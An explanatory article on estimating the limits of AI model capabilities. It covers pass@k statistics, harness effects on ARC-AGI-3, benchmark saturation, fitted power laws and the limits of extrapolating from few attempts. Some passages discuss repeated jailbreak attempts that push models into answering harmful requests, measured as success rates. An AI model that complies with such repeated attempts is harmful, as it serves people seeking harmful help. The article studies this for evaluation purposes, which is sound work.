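# Estimating the Limits of an AI Model's Abilities from Progressively Harder Tests

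## What is a capability ceiling, and why estimate it from harder and harder tests?

A capability ceiling is the most that an AI model can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, including the number of attempts it gets and the tools and computing power it may use. Developers and governments care about ceilings because they have to decide whether a model is safe to release, and one short round of testing gives them only part of the information they need.

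Researchers estimate a model's limits using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A task can be an exam question, a faulty program to repair or a small puzzle game, and the score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. As models improve, their scores on any one benchmark climb, until the leading models all do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers call this saturation. Someone then builds a harder benchmark, and after a few years there is a series of them. The series can sometimes be treated like a set of finer and finer rulers, each bringing the estimate nearer to some true length. Whether this works depends on which limit one wants to estimate, and on an assumption about how the measurements converge that people often make without noticing.

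### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model solves a task that it could not have solved by luck or from memory, it is able to solve that task, even if it later fails. A failure is much weaker evidence. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have failed because the instructions were unclear, the software around it discarded notes it needed, or that attempt happened to go wrong. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

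Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show its full ability, using better prompts, tools, more computing, or extra training on the kind of task at hand (fine-tuning). It can change a model's score greatly, as an experiment with ARC-AGI shows. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and puts a model into small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells without giving it the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes an experiment with harnesses, the programs that pass observations and moves between a model and a task and may add memory, tools or advice. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on the rest. On a variant of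 the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with one of the harnesses. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without that harness.

Before anyone wrote the harness, the two zeros looked identical. The second zero on BP35 doesn't settle much either, since someone might write a better harness. The foundation draws a different conclusion, and it has a point, because the people who built the harness put their own strategies into it, so part of the 97.1% is due to them. The definition of a ceiling therefore has to include the conditions, since Opus 4.6 alone and Opus 4.6 with that harness have different ceilings on the same game.

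Successes need checking too. The foundation's earlier paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), treats scores below 5% on that benchmark as noise. Memory is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC's numbering of colours although the prompt didn't mention it, and the foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles really can solve them, but its success shows a narrower ability than the designers meant to test.

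Bad luck is the easiest obstacle to remove, because one can let the model try again. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Underneath it lies the per-task success probability, p, which is the chance that one attempt by a given model solves a given task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has probability p = 0.1 of solving a task on each attempt, it fails 90% of the time on a single attempt. Its chance of solving the task at least once rises to about 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with fifty. If p is exactly zero, the model will never solve the task, however many attempts it gets. But a finite run of failures cannot distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a billion.

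### How far the set-up moves the result

On ARC-AGI-3, better models have not so far become less dependent on the software around them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI got 38.3% when it ran the same model through its own interface with two settings switched on, one that keeps the reasoning between moves and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off.

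The gap persisted at the top of the scale. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that preserves its internal reasoning, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). The standard-harness score also depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed, rising from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, the model scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. The simplest explanation is that the model could work out the games but kept losing track of its earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with an adapter in November. It gives an even wider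 gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 49.8% against 97.5%.

In his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder also carried, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This seems about right for estimating a ceiling, since the ceiling that matters is the one users can reach. Chollet concedes that it makes comparisons between companies messier. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, well ahead of the model that scores 100% with its adapter.

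The marking rule is also part of the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model needs to finish a level with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. The foundation also stops a model after about five times the human number of moves, at which point finishing would earn around 4%. Every leading model scored under 1% in total at the launch in March 2026, but a model with that score may still have finished some levels using many more moves than the baseline. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person completes them all.

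### What a model can do and what it does every time

Pass@k is a good statistic when failures can be thrown away. For example, someone who wants one working attack on a computer system may not mind nine broken ones. But an office that wants a model to run its payroll needs it to be right every time, so the relevant quantity is the chance of being right on all k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, that chance is p^k. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four in a row right about 89% of the time, and twenty in a row about 54%.

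Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark, built at Google, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and in every family they got at least one right answer within the attempts allowed. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

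The team kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so these numbers do not measure how reliable models are on everyday questions in general. But the experiment shows that a measure of reliability can separate models widely on the same questions where a measure of the ceiling barely tells them apart.

### Four limits that are easy to confuse

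The word "limit" covers several quantities in this field, and a different series of tests leads to each.

If the model and the tasks stay fixed while the number of attempts grows, pass@1, pass@10 and pass@1,000 form a series. Its limit is the share of those tasks the model would solve given unlimited attempts.

Alternatively, an evaluator can keep the model and the number of attempts fixed and make the tasks harder. The limit is then the hardest task the model can do, or more exactly the difficulty at which its success rate falls below a chosen level. Finding this limit requires a scale of difficulty, and a common one is the time people need to complete a task. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a puzzle from the first ARC-AGI benchmark takes a person about 30 seconds on average, and one from the second takes about 300 seconds.

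A third series keeps the tasks fixed and changes the model, in the hope of learning what larger or later models will reach. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, which the ARC Prize Foundation regards as within noise. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Testing a different model doesn't show o3's ceiling, which may or may not have been well above 3% with more attempts or a better harness.

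The last quantity is the worst behaviour in mass use, where the number of uses is what grows. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. A test of 1,000 conversations will miss it 99.9% of the time, but a billion conversations will contain about a thousand cases. Average scores don't help here, because a model with an excellent average can still behave terribly in the worst case.

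### The convergence assumption

Nobody can run unlimited attempts or test next year's model today, so each of these estimates involves extrapolation. The extrapolation assumes that the estimates approach a fixed value as the tests get finer or harder, at a rate we can infer from the earlier steps. We can call this the convergence assumption.

In an invented example, a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with one attempt, 60% with ten, 70% with a hundred and 75% with a thousand. Each gain is half the one before, and if that pattern continues, the success rate approaches 80%. But the same measurements also fit gains that stay at 5 points for every further tenfold increase in attempts, in which case the model reaches 100% at a hundred million attempts. These measurements can't show which pattern is right, so the estimated ceiling depends on which one we assume.

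Scores across successive models can mislead even more, because they may look stable before they start to rise. In March 2026, the leading models from four companies scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and someone looking for a fixed value would have put it near zero. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. This was roughly right on the standard harness and entirely right with adapters, though so few points gave little basis for the prediction. Claude Opus 5 set the next record, 30.2%, also in July.

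Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, had given a reason to expect this pattern. He argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that models already do with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks they cannot do at all. As evidence, he cites a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which has no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions, all of which were central nine years later. For tasks on which models still score zero, he would reason from how much computing and data the human brain needs, which avoids extrapolating a flat line but leaves very wide uncertainty.

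Another complication with ARC-AGI-3 is that developers could see its format once it was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was developed after that. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, Opus 5's lead over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results don't prove that Anthropic trained for the test, but they do mean that a rising series of scores may partly reflect developers' growing familiarity with the benchmark.

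### When the test runs out

A model that scores 100% has a ceiling at or above the top of the test, but the score doesn't show how far above. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation. They count a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models are bunched together at a low level, they call this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

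To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then compute an index exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. They call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an index above 0.9.

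The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks. The index does not measure whether scores are near the top, so it can also count a benchmark as saturated when scores have merely stalled. It also treats a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. When the team used the full number instead, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The team found less saturation in benchmarks with larger test sets, but this is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean smaller standard errors. A more interesting result is that keeping the questions hidden made no measurable difference, though this rests on only four private benchmarks.

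Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that models had not yet saturated, but high scores soon followed. Opus 5 reached 97.5% on the first version, and Faisal reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% on the second version's private questions. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

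## How much more would a model solve if it could try many more times?

In theory, a language model with unlimited attempts would solve every problem. It writes an answer one small piece of text at a time, picking each piece at random according to a set of probabilities. If no piece ever has probability zero, every possible answer eventually comes up, including the correct one. Typing at random would eventually produce the correct answer too, so the more useful question is how much the model would solve in a thousand or a million attempts, and whether evaluators can find out without running them all.

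### From one task to a whole benchmark

A benchmark has many tasks, each with its own per-task success probability p, so its pass@k is the average of the single-task formula over all of them:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)^k].

Averaging the p's first and then applying the formula gives a different result. Take a benchmark of two tasks, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.01. The average p is 0.255, and putting that into the formula gives a predicted pass@10 of 95%. The actual pass@10 is about 55%, because the easy task has a 99.9% chance of being solved in ten attempts and the hard one has a 9.6% chance. Hard tasks keep the average down even over many attempts, and most of the mathematics below is about how many of them there are.

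Nobody observes p directly. If a model makes N attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the obvious estimate is c/N, but putting c/N into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. The formula flattens out as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it lowers it. Chen and colleagues (2021) derived a formula without this bias for testing models that write code. It asks what would have happened if the evaluator had kept only k of the N attempts, chosen at random:

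pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k attempts from the N − c failures) / (ways to choose k attempts from all N).

Suppose two of ten attempts succeed and we want pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The obvious method gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The better formula works only when k is no larger than N, so ten attempts give no direct estimate of pass@100. It also returns zero for any task with no successful attempts.

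### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, got around the restriction on k by making very many attempts. They tested models on school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), theorems to prove in a language that a computer can check (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and real faults in software projects (SWE-bench Lite). Two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in the first four sets. Repairing software takes a long exchange with the code, so for SWE-bench Lite the team used a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and stopped at 250 attempts.

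The DeepSeek model repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt. Weak models gained even more. Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, which the team attributes to too little code in their training data.

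The 57% may be too high, because MATH is marked only on the final answer, and a model that makes 10,000 guesses will hit some short answers by luck. Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 correct solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to GSM8K problems. Over 90% used valid reasoning, even on problems that the model rarely got right. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct is much stronger than Pythia-160M, and GSM8K is easier than MATH, so this doesn't show that Pythia-160M was reasoning.

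With this many attempts, grading errors also start to matter. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every GSM8K problem in the sample except one, and the answer key for that one was wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a repair on one run and fail it on another, so more attempts also gave the model more chances to pass by luck. In CodeContests, by contrast, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct.

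Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. A proof checker can do this, but the team had no checker for MATH, so they tried picking the most common answer or scoring the answers with another model. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the best of these methods selected a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. These lower figures are closer to the limit of what a user without a checker can get from the model.

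To describe how the share of solved problems, S, grows with the number of attempts, Brown and colleagues fitted the curve

log S ≈ a·k^b.

When a and b are both negative, the formula makes S rise toward 100% as k increases, so the curve cannot level off at a lower value. For example, fitting the curve to the two SWE-bench Lite figures, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, gives a value of about −1.84 for a and about −0.21 for b. That curve reaches roughly 76% at 10,000 attempts and 90% at a million. The formula fitted most of the team's results well, but not all of them, and its fit was worst on MiniF2F-MATH.

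### Where the power law comes from

When S is close to 1, −log S is almost equal to 1 − S, the share of problems still unsolved. The fitted curve therefore implies that the unsolved share falls as a power of k, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. This is odd because the unsolved share is an average, across problems, of the chance that every attempt fails, and on any single problem that chance falls exponentially, which is much faster. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and about 0.003% after a hundred.

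Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the answer in the tasks with p near zero. Let f(p) be the density of tasks at each success probability, so that the area under f between two values of p is the share of tasks between them. The unsolved share after k attempts is then

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). A task with p = 10/k has about a 0.005% chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts, while a task with p = 0.1/k has about a 90% chance. So after k attempts, the unsolved tasks are roughly those with p below 1/k. As k grows, this cutoff moves towards zero, and soon only the shape of f very close to zero affects how many tasks remain unsolved.

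Now suppose that near zero f(p) is approximately C·p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Putting this into the integral gives

U(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just another constant once b is fixed. This is a power law, and its exponent comes from how densely the tasks crowd towards zero. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, then b = 1 and U(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. If b = 0.3, many more tasks sit close to zero, and a tenfold increase in attempts only halves the unsolved share.

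Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions f must have this shape near zero if the whole set follows a power law with exponent b. They checked the theory on Brown's Pythia attempts at 128 MATH problems, and on attempts by Hughes and colleagues (2024) to jailbreak several leading models into answering 159 harmful requests that they should refuse. For each individual problem or request, the failures fell exponentially, in line with the formula. In most cases the success probabilities also had the long tail towards zero that the theory requires.

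The most convincing evidence for the theory is the exception, Llama 3 8B. It complied with every request within the attempts allowed, so its distribution of per-attempt success rates had no tail near zero, and its unsolved share fell faster than any power law. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed this anomaly, and the theory explains it without extra assumptions.

The paper offers two guesses about why success probabilities have such a tail. People may design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and researchers may prefer to write about data that make a neat power law. Either way, the exponent depends on the selection of tasks as well as the model. The derivation also assumes that no group of tasks has a success probability of exactly zero. If 5% of the tasks were impossible for the model, the curve would flatten at 95%, though a limited number of attempts might not reveal this.

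### Predicting many attempts from a few

If the tail determines the curve, evaluators can estimate the tail from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest. A hundred attempts cannot distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0.0001, since both will usually produce no successes, but evaluators do know how many tasks produced none. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of p into bins and fitted a distribution that puts the right share of tasks in each bin, including the lowest. On artificial data with a known exponent, the error in their estimate of the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the pass@k curve.

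Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, later criticised both methods in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They consider an evaluator who can run only a few attempts per task but wants pass@k for a much larger k. The common approach is to compute pass@k for small k, plot it on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Ordinary line fitting treats the points as independent measurements with equal noise, but here every point comes from the same attempts, and the noise varies with k.

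A more basic problem is that the curve's early slope may differ from its later slope. Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. Between one and ten attempts, it drops from 90% to 14%, mostly because the first term shrinks. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot predicts that 0.4% will remain unsolved after a thousand attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, about seven times as much, because the second term shrinks more slowly and by then is much larger than the first.

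The binning method puts too much weight near p = 0, so it underestimates pass@k for large k. Kazdan and colleagues replace it with a Beta-Binomial model, which uses the raw counts of successes and attempts. They assume that the tasks' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a task with success probability p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting Beta distribution to estimate pass@k.

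For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the model solves 25% of the tasks with one attempt at each, 89% with a hundred and 98.9% with ten thousand. Since α is the exponent b of the power law, a hundredfold increase in attempts here cuts the unsolved share by a factor of about ten.

As a second improvement, Kazdan and colleagues always give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. They do this because further attempts at a task the model has already solved a few times add almost no information about the tail. To support this rule, they work out how an evaluator who knew every task's p would best allocate attempts for a simpler estimator. By their formula, that evaluator would concentrate on tasks with p near 1/(2k), which for pass@1,000 means one success in 2,000 attempts.

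In an artificial case, half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half are impossible, so pass@k approaches 50% as k grows. If attempts are spread evenly, the method can't separate the impossible tasks from hard ones, and its prediction is too high. If most attempts go to the tasks the model has failed so far, the prediction soon settles near the correct value.

To test the methods on real data, the team used the earlier records of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They fitted each method to a small part of the records and compared its predictions with pass@k computed from all of them, for k between 10 and 1,000. Their own method's predictions were the closest across the models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was at most about a third as large.

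This margin is partly due to a weak baseline. The line-fitting method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k, and it often predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the tasks. The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted cannot exceed 100% as long as its a is negative. The test behind the paper's clearest figures also somewhat favored the new method. With 64 artificial tasks and a total of only 256 attempts, spread evenly, the typical error in pass@1,000 was 17 percentage points for binning and 0.4 points for the Beta-Binomial model. But the team drew the success probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, which is itself a Beta distribution, so the model's assumption was exactly right. On the real datasets, the team found it hard to separate the benefit of the extra attempts at hard tasks from the benefit of the better statistical model.

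More data would not remove the dependence on that assumption. Kazdan and colleagues show that as the number of attempts grows, their estimate converges to the prediction of the best-fitting Beta distribution, which they point out may differ from the true pass@k. The convergence assumption can therefore hold literally even if the estimates approach a wrong value.

The method also requires attempts to be independent, so it doesn't cover a model that reads its error messages and tries again, or an attacker who adapts to each refusal. 10,000 attempts per task are too few to measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users needs predictions for far more attempts than that.

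### Counting what has not turned up yet

So far the tasks have come from a fixed list, but for some abilities nobody has such a list. For example, asking a model how many theorems it knows doesn't help, because models give inconsistent or inflated numbers, and asking it to name theorems mostly brings up the famous ones.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they catch. A species that turns up with probability p in each catch is still missing after k catches with probability (1 − p)^k, the same expression as for an unsolved task. The rare species are the best clue to the total number. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many others that were missed by chance.

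Two standard estimators make this precise. Write n for the number of catches, s for the number of species seen, f₁ for the number seen exactly once and f₂ for the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next catch is a new species is f₁/n. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of species, in a form that corrects for bias, is

s + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

If 100 catches include 40 species, 20 of them caught once and 10 caught twice, the next catch has about a 20% chance of being a new species, and Chao1 puts the total at about 57. Chao1 estimates a lower bound, since any number of other species may be too rare to affect the counts.

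*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), from the University of Pennsylvania, uses a statistical method called KnowSum to estimate how much language models know beyond what they express, such as theorems they haven't listed. In its experiments, models typically expressed only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. Including the unexpressed knowledge also changed the ranking of the models, so a model that lists fewer theorems than another may know more of them. The estimate covers only what a model would eventually name in reply to a certain kind of request, not whether it could prove or use the theorems it names.

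*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies species counting to a limit on elicitation, the score a given model could reach with the best possible prompt. The species here are prompt fragments, which are short instructions such as "no filler words". The team collected fragments by asking a model for suggestions and cutting up prompts that an automatic optimiser had written. They added the helpful ones to a prompt one at a time and recorded the score after each addition. They then used Chao1 to estimate how many fragments exist in total, and fitted a curve to the scores to estimate how much the missing ones would add.

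The estimated total number of fragments depends heavily on which model suggests them and on the rule for treating two fragments as the same. For one benchmark, the estimate was 337 when the small model Qwen3-8B suggested the fragments and 1,061 when a leading model did. When the team treated two fragments as the same only if their wording overlapped a lot, nearly every fragment was unique and the supply looked endless. With a looser rule, the same fragments gave finite totals, from about 190 to 550 depending on the benchmark. When the team repeated the estimate of 337 with one of the three collection runs left out, the results ranged from 159 to 498.

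On four of five benchmarks, fragments that had turned up only once were more valuable than those that had turned up three or more times. This suggests that rare fragments may be worth finding, so the number still missing may matter.

### A fitted limit below the observed score

To estimate the best achievable score, Spangher and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to the scores. One is a power law,

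score = a − b·k^(−c),

where k is now the number of fragments in the prompt and a is the limit as k grows. The other is an exponential, which approaches its limit faster. The table gives the last score in each series and the limits that different fits produce, for Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks. In the last column, the team forced the power law to rise and to end no lower than the best score already observed.

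| Benchmark | Last score | Power-law limit | Exponential limit | Constrained power-law limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | .593 | .611 | .600 | .644 |
| IFBench | .855 | .856 | .856 | .892 |
| HoVer | .560 | .592 | .570 | .660 |
| LiveBench | .658 | .778 | .723 | .778 |
| AIME | .533 | .480 | .445 | .633 |
| PUPA | .891 | .889 | .888 | .952 |

The row for AIME, a mathematics competition, can't be right, because it gives ceilings of .480 and .445 for a model that has just scored .533 and had scored .633 earlier in the series. The scores move in steps of 1/30, so these two are 16 and 19 correct answers out of 30. The scores had gone up and down by two or three questions, and the fitting program allowed b to be negative, so it fitted them with a curve that falls towards its limit from above. It then reported that lower limit as the ceiling.

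Forcing the curve to rise removes the absurdity, but the resulting limits add little to the observed scores. On five of the six benchmarks, the constrained limit equals the best score observed so far, and on LiveBench it is .010 higher. The highest of many noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck, so .633 may overstate what the best AIME prompt would score on a second run.

In the team's backtests, the fitted curves predicted later scores well but often set the limit too low. A power law fitted to the early scores had a median error of about .02 when predicting up to eight fragments ahead. But later scores rose above the fitted limit 27% of the time, compared with the team's target of 5%, and did so more than half the time on HoVer and LiveBench. With the constrained version, 2.4% of later scores were above the limit up to eight fragments ahead, although the evidence comes from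 just six series.

In the same paper, Spangher and colleagues also fitted limits on what larger models will reach, and these are just as sensitive to the set-up. They had 14 open models judge texts by 1,270 criteria, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For each criterion, they plotted how well a model's judgments agreed with those of the other models against a measure of its general capability. On 65 criteria, agreement appeared to level off at a low value, which they interpret as a limit on what such models can convey in words. The number of such criteria fell from 65 to 12 when they kept the judgments but calculated capability differently from the same test, and rose to 273 when they only ranked the models from weakest to strongest and spaced them evenly.

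## Can a limited number of attempts show where the curve stops?

Suppose a model makes one attempt at every task in a benchmark and solves half of them. If every task has a success probability p of 0.5, the model would solve 99.9% of the tasks within ten attempts, and its ceiling is 100%. But the model could also get the same score if half of the tasks have p = 1 and the other half have p = 0. In that case, more attempts would not solve any more tasks, and the ceiling is 50%.

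Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help tell these cases apart. With a million tasks, the model would solve about half in either case, so the evaluator would know the 50% success rate very precisely but learn nothing more about the ceiling.

Pass@k always converges as k grows, including in both of these cases, because extra attempts can't lower it and it can't exceed 100%. Its limit is the share of tasks with p above zero. So the doubtful part of the convergence assumption is that we can tell from the early steps where the estimates will stop.

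A second attempt at each task would separate the two cases. If every p is 0.5, half of the tasks will show one success and one failure, whereas if every p is 0 or 1, none will. But two attempts leave other cases that look identical. Say the model succeeds twice on a third of the tasks, once on a third and never on a third. At least three quite different benchmarks would give exactly this result:

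| Success probabilities of the tasks | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter have p = 0, the rest p = 2/3 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 75.0% | 75% |
| All values from 0 to 1 equally common | 66.7% | 75.0% | 90.9% | 100% |
| A quarter have p = 1, the rest p = 1/3 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 98.7% | 100% |

A third attempt would distinguish these three benchmarks, since they differ in pass@3. But other benchmarks would have the same results for three attempts and different results for the fourth.

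### Why more tasks cannot replace more attempts

Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the same problem arises for any fixed number of attempts. They assume that attempts at a task are independent and that tasks are drawn at random from one source. The evaluator makes n attempts at each task and counts how many tasks had no successes, one success, and so on up to n.

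These counts depend on the success probabilities only through the first n moments, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. The average of p², for example, is the chance that two attempts at a randomly chosen task both succeed. An evaluator can estimate it directly from two attempts at each task, but not from one.

Pass@k depends on the first k moments. Writing m₁, m₂ and m₃ for the first three, and multiplying out the formula for three attempts, gives

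pass@3 = 3m₁ − 3m₂ + m₃.

In the example with the thirds, m₁ is 1/2 and m₂ is 1/3, so pass@3 equals 1/2 + m₃. Two attempts don't measure m₃, but since every p lies between 0 and 1, the first two moments restrict it to between 0.222 and 0.278. This puts pass@3 between 72.2% and 77.8%. That interval is an identified range, which contains every value compatible with the data if we assume no curve. The first and last rows of the table give its two ends. The range for pass@10 is wider, from 75.0% to 98.7%.

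With n attempts per task, the success counts determine pass@k for k up to n, and more tasks make the estimate more precise. For k above n, the counts generally determine only a range of possible values. Adding tasks cannot remove this range, because pass@k then depends on higher moments of the distribution of success rates across tasks, which can be estimated only with more attempts per task.

This also affects the power laws that Schaeffer and colleagues traced to tasks with p near zero. Singh and Singh take the benchmark on which all values of p are equally common, where the unsolved share follows a power law. They construct a second benchmark whose tasks share a finite set of success probabilities, all above zero. With 64 attempts per task, the two produce exactly the same counts, but on the second benchmark the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. In another pair that 64 attempts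 can't distinguish, the unsolved share follows a power law with the same exponent on both benchmarks, but after very many attempts one has five times as many unsolved tasks as the other.

### When the counts leave only one possibility

Two attempts at each task would, however, be enough to determine the ceiling in both of the cases at the start of this section. If a model never gets a mixed result, every p must be 0 or 1, and pass@k is the same for every k. If instead the results look exactly like pairs of coin tosses with one shared probability, the variance of p is zero and every task has that probability. In general, the range shrinks to a point when the moments lie at the edge of what is mathematically possible, where only one distribution of p can produce them.

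An evaluator usually can't be sure of being at that edge. If a hundred tasks produce no mixed results, such results are probably rare, but a few of the tasks that failed twice could easily have p = 0.01.

Another solution is to increase the number of attempts along with the number of tasks. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), which compares models before and after reinforcement learning, includes a proof that the whole distribution of p is identified if both numbers grow without limit. This result doesn't help an evaluator who is limited to 16 attempts per task.

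The method of Kazdan and colleagues, which gives extra attempts to the tasks that a model keeps failing, lies in between. Singh and Singh accept that it can help, and object only to the idea that it removes the need for an assumption. Making 500 attempts at the hardest tasks reveals much more about them than making 16, but still requires an assumption about the next 5,000.

### Sixteen attempts compared with ten thousand

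In practice, the width of the range depends on the benchmark. To measure it, Singh and Singh used records published by Brown and colleagues for two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 10,000 attempts at each problem. They treated the share of successful attempts at each problem as its true p, and calculated the counts an evaluator would see with 16 or 64 attempts per problem and an unlimited supply of similar problems. From these counts they worked out the identified range for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

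| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B on MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| 70B on MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| 70B on GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| 70B on CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the top of the range for the 70B model is about 2,600 times the bottom on MATH, but only 1.5 times the bottom on CodeContests. These factors can mislead, because in terms of problems solved, the MATH range is much more informative for most purposes. It runs from 92.4% to almost 100%, so an evaluator would at least know that the model solves nearly everything, while the CodeContests range runs from 22.5% to 49.7%.

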